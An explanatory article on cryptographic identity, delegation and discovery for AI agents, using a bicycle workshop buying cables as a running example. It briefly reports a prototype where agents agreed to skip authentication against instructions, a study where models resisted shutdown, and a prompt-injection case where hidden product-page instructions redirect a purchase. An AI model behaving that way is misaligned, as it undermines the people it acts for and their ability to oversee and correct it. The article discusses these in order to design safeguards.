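# Persistent identities and a shared social network for AI agents

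## What would it mean to give AI agents identities and a shared network?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting, buying or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Agents belonging to different people and companies increasingly interact online, and usually neither side can reliably verify the other's identity. One proposal would give each agent a public profile describing what it does and a cryptographic identity, a name it can prove mathematically is its own. Agents could then look one another up on a shared network, exchange messages and keep records of past dealings.

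Parts of this already exist for other purposes. Browsers use cryptographic certificates to verify websites' addresses, and people find each other through social networks. Agents are a harder case because they are software. Someone can copy an agent, restart it without its memory, or rewrite its instructions between messages, and whoever is talking to it may not notice.

### Agents, instances and principals

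There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the common ones are similar. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe agents as systems that can make decisions and act on them with limited human supervision. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, writes that an agent differs from a simple chatbot in that it chooses when to act, changes its plan as it goes, uses tools such as databases and outside services, and carries memory from one session to the next. These abilities also make an agent hard to identify in any useful sense. A conventional program does a fixed job, so knowing which program is calling a service is enough to predict most of what it will do. An agent's actions depend on what it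 has just read, so the same agent may attempt very different things on two occasions.

An AI agent is built on a model, a trained network that turns input text into output text. A company can train a model once and run it for millions of customers, so the agents of two rival firms may well use the same one. A developer turns a model into an agent by adding instructions, tools and access rights. Each time someone starts that agent, they create an instance, a running copy with its own context and memory. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a single configuration may run as thousands of instances at once.

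Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, give three reasons why instances that start out the same can diverge. Users may give them different instructions, an attacker may hijack one, or one may malfunction. So a complaint about "the agent" could concern the model, the way a developer set it up, or one instance that read a malicious web page. Agents can also start other agents to do part of a job. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that even specialists at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have been imprecise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.

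The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. It need not be the company that trained the model or the one whose computers the agent runs on. An agent has no legal standing of its own, so if it makes a bad purchase, a person or organisation has to pay.

### How agents identify themselves today

Programs mostly don't prove their identity when they send requests to one another. They send these requests through an application programming interface (API), and the service that receives them commonly requires an API key. The service issues this long string of characters to a customer, whose software includes it with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, explains that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that gets hold of it can use it. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and a key typically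 gives access to far more of a service than the task requires.

In the other common arrangement, the agent logs in as its user. This is quick to set up, but Kalyanasundaram calls it corrosive to accountability. The service's logs attribute the agent's actions to the user, and the agent has all of the user's permissions, even for a small task.

These habits appear to be widespread. In survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Organisations can at least employ someone to manage access. NIST expects consumers' agents to be harder to manage, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

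Even a well-guarded key would not be much use on a network of strangers, because a key for a hotel-booking service, for example, identifies a customer only to that service. An agent could state its name in each request, but Chan and colleagues note that an attacker could state the same name.

### A purchasing agent meets an unknown supplier

Suppose a small bicycle workshop uses an agent to buy parts. The owner has asked it for 400 brake cables by Friday and given it a limit of €1,200. A supplier agent that the purchasing agent has never dealt with offers the cables at €2.60 each, or €1,040 in total, and asks for half of that, €520, in advance. The purchasing agent has to decide whether to pay it.

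An identity helps the workshop's purchasing agent tell whether it is dealing with the same party as before. At a first meeting, this does little beyond confirming that the agent sending the invoice is the one that made the offer. Identity is more useful after the deal, when the purchasing agent will want to return to a supplier that delivered good cables, rather than to an impostor using its name, and to recognise a cheat that delivered nothing. A supplier that is new to the workshop may also have dealt with other buyers, but their experience is useful only if everyone means the same supplier by the same name.

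Discovery is how the purchasing agent came across the supplier. The agent may have searched a directory, followed another agent's recommendation, or received an unsolicited message. Some of these routes are more reassuring than others. For example, a listing in a directory that accepts every applicant shows only that someone applied.

Coordination is whether the two agents can do something together. They have to agree on the length of the cables, the delivery date, the order of payment and what happens if half the shipment is late, and then both have to do what they agreed. A supplier with a verified identity can still misread the order, while two agents that know nothing about each other can trade quite safely if a payment service holds the money until the cables arrive. Identity, discovery and coordination are separate problems, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

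The supplier is taking a risk too, so it needs some assurance that the purchasing agent is allowed to spend the workshop's money. Flanagan stresses that this is a question of authority, because knowing which software is making a request doesn't help much in deciding whether to allow it, and a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Identity matters more once something has gone wrong. If an agent overspends or buys an item its user told it not to buy, somebody has to work out who was involved, what each party was allowed to do and who pays.

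Much of the official work on agent identity does not yet cover this case. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's planned project to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can see and control more, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Inside one company, a central system can verify every agent. The workshop and its would-be supplier share no such system, so the supplier must bring whatever proof it has.

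### Key pairs and signatures

Such proof usually relies on a key pair. The agent's software generates two long, mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. The pair is easy to generate, but working out the private key from the public one is infeasible in practice.

To sign a message, the software uses the message and the private key to calculate a signature, a short piece of data that goes out with the message. Anyone who has the public key can use it to check the signature against the message. The check fails if someone has changed even one character of the message or made the signature with a different private key.

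For the workshop, a second purchase might go like this:

1. The purchasing agent kept the supplier's public key from the last order. It now makes up a random number and sends it to the agent that says it is the same supplier.
2. The supplier agent signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The purchasing agent checks the signature against the public key on file. If the check succeeds, the other side holds the same private key as last time.

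The number has to be new on each occasion. Otherwise an eavesdropper could record the supplier's answer and replay it later.

With an API key, the customer's software sends a secret that anyone who intercepts it can reuse. A key pair avoids this risk because, as Kalyanasundaram notes, no shared secret is sent. The workshop could publish all its suppliers' public keys without enabling anyone to impersonate a supplier.

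A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain private key approved a certain message. It does not show who that holder is, whether the holder is honest, or whether the same model and instructions are behind the key as last month. A thief who copies the supplier's private key can sign as the supplier. An attacker who slips false instructions to the supplier's agent can get the agent to sign a message, and that signature will pass every check. Key pairs are also free, and a computer can make one in a fraction of a second, so a supplier that has cheated one workshop can approach the next with a new key and a clean history.

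### What a shared network would need

Signatures therefore supply only part of what the purchasing agent is missing. A shared social layer for agents, meaning the common services through which they could recognise, find and deal with one another, would need at least the following:

- A durable name, which the supplier agent keeps when it moves to another server or a newer model. Decentralized identifiers, a web standard, are one way to tie such a name to a public key.
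- A public profile that states what the agent can do and how to reach it.
- A directory in which other agents can search those profiles.
- A way to exchange messages, in a format that agents from different makers can all process.
- A record of past conduct. Chan and colleagues compare this to the tail number of an aircraft, which leads to the incident and maintenance history of that particular plane.
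- A route to someone responsible, whom others can contact when the agent malfunctions or owes them money. Kalyanasundaram treats a unique identity and a liable owner as the two things that no agent may lack.
- A way to revoke an identity after a theft of the private key, or when the agent retires. Kalyanasundaram would have the retirement of an agent also cancel the identities of any sub-agents it has created, since ownerless identities otherwise pile up unnoticed.

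These requirements depend on one another. A record of bad conduct is of little use if the agent it describes can switch to a new name. Revocation protects only those who check for it before they pay, and a contact address is not much help if nobody has verified that it leads to a real business.

Some of them also have drawbacks for honest users. If an agent uses the same name everywhere, different services can combine what they know. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview that their employer must not hear about. No single company in that transaction needs all of those facts, but a common identifier could let someone piece them together. The bicycle workshop has a milder version of the problem, because competitors could use a public record of its dealings to see what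 it buys and from whom. It might reasonably want its agent to use different names with different suppliers. Fraudsters would also want to use several names, and it would be hard to design a network that lets the workshop do this but stops them.

### From the 2024 proposal to the standards work of 2026

The idea is recent. In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for individual instances of AI systems. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent, an open protocol that lets agents from different makers describe themselves and exchange messages. Two months later Google handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it that March.

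Standards bodies began serious work on the subject in 2026. NIST published its concept paper on 5 February and, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched a broader initiative on agent standards twelve days later. In March the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for logging in, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on were still maturing. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), but in November the demonstration project suggested in the concept paper was still being planned.

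Other organisations are working on related problems. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. An IETF group called Web Bot Auth is developing a cryptographic way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found that the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, directly duplicate each other's work less than the number of new groups might suggest.

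## How can an agent prove who it is?

The bicycle workshop could recognise its supplier at a second purchase because it had kept the supplier's public key. At a first meeting, the workshop has no key on file, and a key sent with an offer could come from an impostor. *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents* (Duda, Korczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity as an identifier together with a public key, and points out that others need a reliable way to look up which key belongs to which identifier, or an attacker could substitute a different key and impersonate the agent.

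A decentralized identifier (DID) is a short line of text that leads to a document listing the public keys of whoever controls it.

### A first meeting, step by step

Suppose the supplier is Keller Cables, whose website is keller-cables.example. Its agent has offered the 400 brake cables for €1,040, with €520 due in advance.

The supplier agent first sends its DID, did:web:keller-cables.example. The middle part is the method, which determines where to look up the keys, and the last part is the name to look up. The purchasing agent can't yet tell who sent the message, since anyone can copy a DID into one.

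The purchasing agent then fetches the DID document, a file that lists public keys, accepted ways of authenticating, and addresses for receiving messages. With the web method, the file is at a fixed address on the supplier's website. Some other methods use a ledger, a database that several organisations run jointly so that no single one can quietly alter it. The document shows that whoever controls keller-cables.example has published these keys, but not who that is or whether the agent that made the offer is connected to the website.

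To make that connection, the purchasing agent sends a random number and the supplier agent signs it. If the signature matches a key in the document, the other side has access to the private key behind the DID. An impostor could still pass this check by forwarding the number to the real supplier agent and returning its answer. To prevent this, Duda and colleagues have each agent also sign a value made only for this conversation. The two agents combine these values into a shared encryption key. An impostor can still forward the messages, but it can't compute the key, so it can't read or alter the rest of the conversation.

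The purchasing agent has now verified that it is talking to the holder of the private key for keller-cables.example. Registering a web address costs a few euros, so the holder could still be a fraudster with a convincing website.

The last step is to check a verifiable credential, a signed statement from an issuer. Say that the local chamber of commerce has stated that this DID belongs to the sales agent of Keller Cables, a registered company. The supplier agent stores the credential itself and shows it on request, so the purchasing agent doesn't have to contact the chamber about this particular sale. It has several things to check:

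- The chamber's signature is valid.
- The credential names the same DID that has just passed the challenge. Otherwise the supplier agent could be showing a copy of another firm's credential.
- The credential has not expired, and the chamber has not withdrawn it.
- The chamber is an issuer that the workshop has decided to trust.

The last check matters most, because anyone with a key pair can issue credentials, including a fraudster who invents an official-sounding chamber. If all four checks succeed, the purchasing agent knows that an organisation it trusts has made this statement about the agent it is talking to. The statement could still be false if the chamber checked carelessly, and even a true statement doesn't show that Keller Cables has 400 cables in stock.

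### Permission to spend the workshop's money

The purchasing agent has to identify itself to the supplier in the same way and show that it may spend the workshop's money. In "Know Your Agent", a product of the identity-verification company Vouched, a user or organisation gives this permission through a delegation, which is a signed grant to a particular agent. According to Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs*, the grant specifies the agent's DID, the exact actions the agent may take, and an expiry time. It can also include conditions, such as a limit on the number of uses.

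An agent that receives a grant may pass part of it to another agent. For example, after the workshop's owner signs a grant, the purchasing agent might bring in a payment agent to send the advance.

| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Workshop owner | Purchasing agent |
| Recipient | Purchasing agent | Payment agent |
| Permitted actions | Request quotes, place orders, make payments | Make payments |
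| Limit | €1,200 in total, for brake cables | One payment of €520 to Keller Cables |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Monday, 15:00 |

The payment agent sends both grants to the workshop's payment service, along with a newly signed request to pay €520. The service starts by checking the owner's signature on the first grant. It then confirms that the agent named in that grant signed the second, and that every term of the second falls within the terms of the first. Finally, it checks that the payment agent signed the request and that both grants are still in force.

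The signed request protects against theft of the grants, because someone who copies both still can't pay anyone without the payment agent's private key. In Vouched's system, each signed request is typically valid for five minutes, and an agent can use it only once.

Suppose that at noon the owner hears from another shop that Keller Cables never delivers, and cancels the first grant. The owner can do this with a status list, one of the published message types in KYA-OS, an open specification for agent identity. The list is a string of ones and zeros with one digit for each grant, and the owner's software changes the digit for the first grant. When the payment agent makes its request at 12:30, the payment service looks up both grants, finds the first one cancelled and refuses to pay. The second grant fails with the first, although nobody cancelled it directly. If the purchasing agent had simply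 lost confidence in the payment agent, it could have cancelled just the second grant and hired another payment agent.

This works only if the service has an up-to-date list. A service that used a copy from 11:00 would have sent the €520, and cancelling the grant would not have recovered the money. Short expiry times limit the damage, which is a good reason to give the payment agent a grant that lasts a few hours instead of the whole week.

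Spending limits have another weakness. The purchasing agent could sign a €520 grant for each of three payment agents. Each grant is within the owner's €1,200 limit, but together they allow €1,560. To catch this, a service would have to add up everything that agents spend under the owner's grant, as well as comparing each grant with the one before it.

Support for chains like this is still patchy. Vouched checks only the last grant and warns customers not to rely on cancellations further up the chain. In the example, such a service would accept the permission for €520 as valid even though the owner had withdrawn the authority behind it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains of more than one step.

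Several groups are working on a standard for proving an agent's identity. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a September draft, would let a service check the entire chain of delegation offline, including the conditions attached to each grant. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one app access to their account on another. OAuth already has extensions for several parts of the problem, but according to the draft, no current specification explains how to combine them for agents.

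### The Berlin prototype

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at Technische Universität Berlin, in which agents carried out such introductions themselves. The researchers created two pairs of agents to represent two organisations, building one pair with the LangChain software toolkit and the other with AutoGen. Each agent had its own DID and a digital wallet for its private key and credentials. The researchers put the DID documents on a public test ledger run by the Canadian province of British Columbia.

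A new agent started with a basic credential that contained little more than the fact that it was an agent. Only its own organisation could verify this credential. The new agent showed it to its organisation's issuing agent, and after the two authenticated each other, the issuer gave the new agent a fuller credential. The new agent could then use Google's Agent2Agent protocol to introduce itself to an agent from the other organisation.

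The researchers deliberately put the language model in charge of the procedure. Ordinary code made and checked the signatures, which a language model can't do itself, but the model decided when to run that code, what data to give it and what to do next, based on instructions in plain English. They chose this design partly for flexibility, since a credential can contain a prose description that a language model can interpret and a conventional program can't.

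The researchers ran each organisation's internal procedure 100 times per model, and the introduction between organisations ten times per model, using OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. Results varied widely. GPT-4.1 completed nearly every run between organisations and nearly every internal run with AutoGen, but had a low completion rate with LangChain, even though the instructions were largely the same. The researchers attributed this partly to differences in how the two toolkits gave the model access to the signing code.

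Many of the failures occurred because agents lost track of the exchange. They asked again for data they had already received, or authenticated successfully and then waited indefinitely instead of moving on to the next step. Sometimes the two agents disagreed about which stage they had reached. In several cases the model dropped a required field or misspelled an attribute when passing along a credential.

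These errors wasted time but were mostly safe. A credential with a misspelt attribute no longer matches its signature, so the check fails and the exchange stops. In a more worrying run, the cryptography worked as designed, but one agent failed to authenticate itself to the other, and the two agreed that one-way authentication was enough, contrary to their instructions. The issuer was then prepared to hand over a credential.

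This was the only security-critical incident in more than 800 runs, but nobody was attacking the system. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a determined stranger could persuade an agent to skip a security check. The models are also old, and current ones would probably make fewer spelling mistakes.

The results depend heavily on how Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built the system, so they don't conclude that language models can never run such procedures. Their next step, however, is to have conventional code pass the credentials back and forth. The model would still decide when to start a conversation, whether to share a credential and how to interpret the claims in it. The change should also make the process faster and cheaper. Ledger lookups and the signing code together took less than 1% of the total time, and much of the rest went on successive calls to the model.

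Better engineering won't settle who decides which issuers deserve trust. The researchers suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS rules, which provide for official lists of trusted issuers but currently cover people and legal entities.

### Web Bot Auth and KYA-OS

Web Bot Auth, the identity scheme with the most downloads, doesn't use DIDs. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) compared public adoption figures from November 2026 and found Web Bot Auth ahead, although Edwards belongs to a working group that develops a rival approach.

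Web Bot Auth helps websites identify which service is sending them automated requests. Websites used to rely on a program's network address and the name it gave for itself, which anyone can copy. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) notes that cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them, so lists of trusted addresses quickly go out of date.

With Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent publishes its public keys on its website. The agent signs each request and attaches the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address of the keys. The receiving site fetches the keys, checks the signature and stores the keys for next time. The site can then allow, limit or block the sender by its verified web address.

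*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the protocol, requires the signature to cover the name of the receiving site but not the page or the content of the message. Anyone who intercepts a request with this minimum signature can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute. An agent can also sign the content, and it should do so when placing an order, because otherwise someone could change 400 cables to 4,000 and the signature would still be valid.

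Large companies have begun to use the protocol, but not for all of their traffic, so a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs some of its requests and advises sites to keep their older checks as the default. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta started signing around 12 October 2026 without an announcement, and that few of its requests carried a signature by the end of that month.

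Even a signed request usually identifies only the company running the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how websites can't identify individual users who reach them through an agent service. If one customer of a popular agent abuses a site, the site may have to tolerate the abuse or block all of the agent's customers. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a newer feature, the Hashed User ID, lets sites act on a single account behind a shared agent.

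KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, is meant to show whom an agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. Vouched developed it and donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry body for identity standards. An agent that uses KYA-OS presents its DID along with a credential that links it to its user and a delegation from that user. In *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Keisner and Hobbs compare this to a power of attorney, which a stranger can verify without having met the attorney.

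Suppose Keller Cables received an order from the workshop. It could use Web Bot Auth to check which company's agent service had sent the request, and KYA-OS to check that the workshop's owner had authorised a purchase of up to €1,200. The two are compatible, and a careful supplier might want both.

A service can claim to support KYA-OS without verifying DIDs, because the first of the specification's three levels accepts existing kinds of login. From the second level up, a service must verify DIDs and check the delegation with each request. There is also little evidence yet of how KYA-OS performs in everyday use. DIF (2026) cites early demonstrations in which agents made purchases for consumers, but gives no figures on errors or fraud.

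### Who holds the private key?

All of these schemes assume the right party controls the private key. KYA-OS requires an agent to generate its own key and never share it. This avoids a central store of keys that an attacker could break into, but it makes the agent's own computer a target. The Berlin researchers kept their keys in ordinary files for simplicity. In a real deployment, an attacker might trick an agent into reading out such a file. A separate signing service that never reveals the key is safer, although a hijacked agent could still ask it for signatures.

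Often the company hosting the agent holds the key instead. Vouched acknowledges that it creates and stores the keys of the agents it hosts, contrary to the KYA-OS specification. Customers then don't have to manage keys themselves, but a dishonest employee of the host, or a hacker who breaks into its systems, could sign as any of those agents.

Owners need their own key for signing grants, and they should keep it away from the agent. If the purchasing agent could use the owner's key, it could write itself a new grant with a higher limit. With separate keys, a thief who steals the agent's key can do only what the existing grants allow, and the owner can cancel those.

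If someone steals an agent's key, Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke it. The operator can only remove the key from its own website, and other sites will accept it until they next refresh their stored copies. Meunier and Major's sample key file lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after its removal. The protocol that Duda and colleagues propose uses a new encryption key for each conversation, so someone who steals an agent's long-term private key can't use it to decrypt old messages.

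Replacing keys regularly also limits how long a stolen one is useful. To do this without interruption, an operator publishes the new key alongside the old one, starts signing with the new key, and later removes the old one. The agent keeps the same identifier throughout, so a supplier that recognised it before will still recognise it. With did:key, the simplest kind of DID, the identifier is derived from the public key, so a new key means a new identity. Vouched recommends this method only for development and short-lived agents.

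If an owner loses a key, recovery depends on where the DID document is stored. With a web-based DID, whoever controls the website can publish a new key. That makes recovery easy, but if Keller Cables let its web address lapse, the next buyer could take over its agent's identity. In the Berlin design, only the holder of the private key can update the document on the ledger. An agent that lost its key could be unable to replace it, and a thief could install a new key and lock out the rightful owner. One way around this is for the owner to name deputies in the DID document in advance.

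### What a valid signature cannot show

A credential that confirms what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do. Even if both agents pass every check, Keller Cables may be a registered company that doesn't intend to deliver. Its agent could also be incompetent and sign a valid delivery note for cables of the wrong length. A credential could state that the agent had passed some test, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

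Hijacking is harder to deal with because the agent's credentials are genuine. The purchasing agent might read a product page with hidden instructions to buy the cables from a more expensive seller, for €1,180. If it placed the order under its own DID, within the owner's limit and before Friday evening, the seller and the payment service would find nothing wrong with the signatures or the grant.

For this reason, *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends that they limit the agent's actions as well as check who sent it and what that person allowed. The safeguards include spending caps, a way to undo mistakes, and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible. The workshop's payment service could do this by asking the owner to approve any payment to a new seller. If the owner didn't notice the problem, the €1,200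 cap would still limit the loss, as long as the service, not the agent, enforced it.

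## What does an identity refer to when an agent can be copied or changed?

A valid signature shows the bicycle workshop that the other side holds the same private key as last time, but not that the agent is the same. Keller Cables could replace almost every part of its sales agent between two orders and keep the key.

### Six things an identifier could name

An identifier for the Keller Cables agent could refer to any of the following:

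- The model, which many unrelated agents may share.
- The software, meaning the program that runs the model and connects it to tools such as the stock list.
- The running instance.
- The memory and configuration files. *Model Medicine* (2026) describes an agent on Moltbook that had two such files, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. Its sub-agent ran on the same model but had no lasting files, so it retained nothing.
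- The key, or the DID that leads to it.
- The principal, in this case Keller Cables.

Researchers disagree about which parts of an agent determine its identity. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the lasting agent as its identity record, its private memory and a versioned body of code, prompts and tools, and treats the model and server as replaceable. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, would change part of an agent's identifier whenever its underlying model changes.

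### One agent, five changes

Suppose that Keller Cables makes five changes to its agent over a year. In March it switches to a newer model. In May the sales manager rewrites the personality file, and in July a technician accidentally wipes the memory. In September the company starts a second copy with the same key to keep up with orders. In December it sells the agent, including its files and key, to another parts dealer. Whether it is still the same agent depends on what the identifier names:

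| Identifier names | New model | Edited personality file | Wiped memory | Two copies, one key | New owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Different | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Software | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Running instance | Different | Different after a restart | Different | Two agents | Same until a restart |
| Memory and configuration files | Same | Different | Different | Same until the copies diverge | Same |
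| Key | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Principal | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different |

The key stays the same throughout, so the workshop's signature check would succeed every time and would not detect any of the changes. The software stays the same too, but thousands of other agents may run on it.

After the switch to a new model, the workshop would want to know whether the agent's good record still predicts how it will behave. The new model might read orders more accurately, or it might be easier to hijack with planted instructions.

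When the personality file changes, it matters what changed and who changed it. A new instruction to promise every customer delivery by Friday would make the agent less reliable, even with the same model. An edit by an intruder would be more worrying than one by the sales manager. For this reason, Zhao and Zhao make continuity depend partly on a traceable version history and on who had the authority to make changes.

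The wiped memory matters if either side still owes the other something. If 200 of the 400 cables had not been delivered, Keller Cables would still owe them, but its agent would have no record of the obligation.

Two copies of an agent with the same key could each sell the last 400 cables to a different buyer, and both signatures would be valid. Otsuka and colleagues point out that cryptography cannot distinguish between copies of an agent. The workshop would want to know how many copies there are and whether they work from the same stock list.

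After the sale, the workshop would need to know who is responsible for late deliveries and whether the new owner deserves the trust the old one earned.

### Identity for refunds and identity for deterrence

Which candidate matters most depends on what the answer is for. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes between "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity connects an agent's action to the person or company behind it. The workshop needs this connection to claim a refund. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, as a unit with stable and coherent goals. The law would need thick identity to deter agents directly, in cases where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

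Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the boundaries matter. If Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. But if the twins are content as long as either one of them succeeds, punishing only one is no use, even if she is the guilty one. Similarly, suspending one copy of the Keller Cables agent would achieve little if the other carried on with the same goals.

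These boundaries are hard to draw in practice because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues cite a Palisade Research experiment in which models sometimes resisted being shut down, and did so more often when the prompt stated that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is weak, since the prompt could have increased resistance just by being more dramatic. Philosophers haven't agreed on a unit either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) ends with three serious candidates for what would count as a single mind in a language model.

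A supplier and a buyer have to do business before that question is answered, so the more practical proposals attach more facts to an identifier and let others judge which changes matter.

### An ID for each instance

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed instance IDs, which consist of an identifier and a set of attributes. One part of the identifier is shared by all instances of a system, and the other is unique to the instance. They define an instance by its user and its history of interaction, so an instance is roughly one chat session. They tentatively suggest three attributes: a system card, which is the developer's description of the system; a database of past incidents; and the IDs of any instances that this one came from or created.

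The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, would issue the IDs, since it can usually see when a user starts a new session. Copies and changes would work as follows:

- If a user saves a session and reloads it later, it keeps its ID, because earlier incidents are still relevant.
- If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor.
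- If a user combines several instances into one, the combination gets a new ID that links to all of them, since the originals can carry on separately.
- If a user fine-tunes a system, meaning that they train it further, the result gets a new system identifier that links to the old one.

An agent's owner may see little reason to show an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest ways for others to give owners a reason. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs before large transfers. Online services could limit how many requests they accept from agents without IDs, and software could warn users about such agents, much as browsers warn about websites without a valid certificate. The proposal recommends limited experiments in high-stakes settings, and agents without IDs would still have access to services.

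In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents at several deployers and has them make fraudulent phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

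The paper also acknowledges that users could get around the system by pasting the contents of one session into another. The deployer would then record no link between the two. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, a problem the paper leaves to future work. Attributes can also be out of date. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. If verification is weak, an attacker could act under someone else's ID, and an innocent user might be blamed.

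The paper presents scenarios rather than trials, and its basic definition of an instance leaves out memory. That omission matters more now that many agents read a memory file at the start of every session. Under that definition, the Keller Cables agent could become a new instance every morning, while the workshop would think of it as one supplier.

### Four layers on one key

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combine several of the candidates. They describe an agent's identity in four layers:

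- The cryptographic layer contains the DID and public key, which anchor the other three.
- The algorithmic layer describes what the agent is made of. It includes the model's version, a snapshot of the configuration and a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one.
- The behavioural layer contains measurements over a period, such as how fast the agent responds and how often it refuses requests.
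- The delegation layer names the owner and lists what the agent may do and until when.

Only the DID has to be unique. Two agents built on the same release of a model have the same hash, so Ramil and colleagues call the hash a partial identifier, which can be used to group agents but not to tell them apart.

The layers are meant to expose an owner who registers one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. The key would still produce valid signatures, and outsiders couldn't recompute the hash because the owner keeps the weights private. They can only compare the agent's behaviour with its record. In a worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the system tolerates a difference of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. The owner gets an alert when the response time reaches 280 milliseconds, but a model that took 230 would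 go unnoticed.

Ramil and colleagues made up these figures as an illustration and did not test the method on real agents. Their proof that the system detects a swap assumes that the swap pushes at least one measurement past its limit. Response time is also unreliable, since a busy network can slow an unchanged model. Tracking more kinds of behaviour would make a swap harder to hide, but publishing the measurements could help competitors work out a trading agent's strategy.

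This approach would cover some of the changes at Keller Cables. An honest company would record the new model and the edited personality file in the algorithmic layer, and the sale in the delegation layer. But none of the listed attributes describes the agent's memory, so wiping it would show up only if the agent's behaviour changed. The framework also assumes that every agent has its own DID, so two copies that share a key would count as one agent.

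### Checking an agent's current state

A credential issued in January doesn't show that an agent's tools still work in June. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's current state as well as its key.

Some checks happen only once, when an issuer prepares the agent's credentials. To confirm which model the agent uses, the issuer sends it a new prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern that anyone can detect using published information. The issuer also tries out the agent's tools and gives it standard tests.

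Other checks take place when two agents meet. If the workshop's purchasing agent used the system with Keller Cables, it would go through three steps:

1. It sends a random number, which the supplier agent signs and returns along with its credentials.
2. It sets a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash of the text. A correct answer shows that the supplier's model and tools are working, and a slow one suggests that the agent is overloaded.
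3. Both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far, and the supplier agent signs its result and sends it over. If the hashes differ, the two sides no longer have the same record.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Alibaba's Qwen models and a test version of Ethereum, a public blockchain. Registering a DID took 15.37 seconds on average over 100 attempts, and they estimate that it would have cost $0.88 on the real network. They then ran the three steps with one to 50 pairs of agents at a time. The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. The identity check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the task took about as long. Comparing the conversations took less than a second. Completed checks rose from 0.07 per second with one pair to 3.25 per second with 50.

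These results show that the system is affordable and that 50 pairs don't overload it, but Xu and colleagues have millions of agents in mind. The experiments measured only speed and cost. Nobody tried to deceive the system, so the claim that it can catch a dishonest agent is supported only by a theoretical argument.

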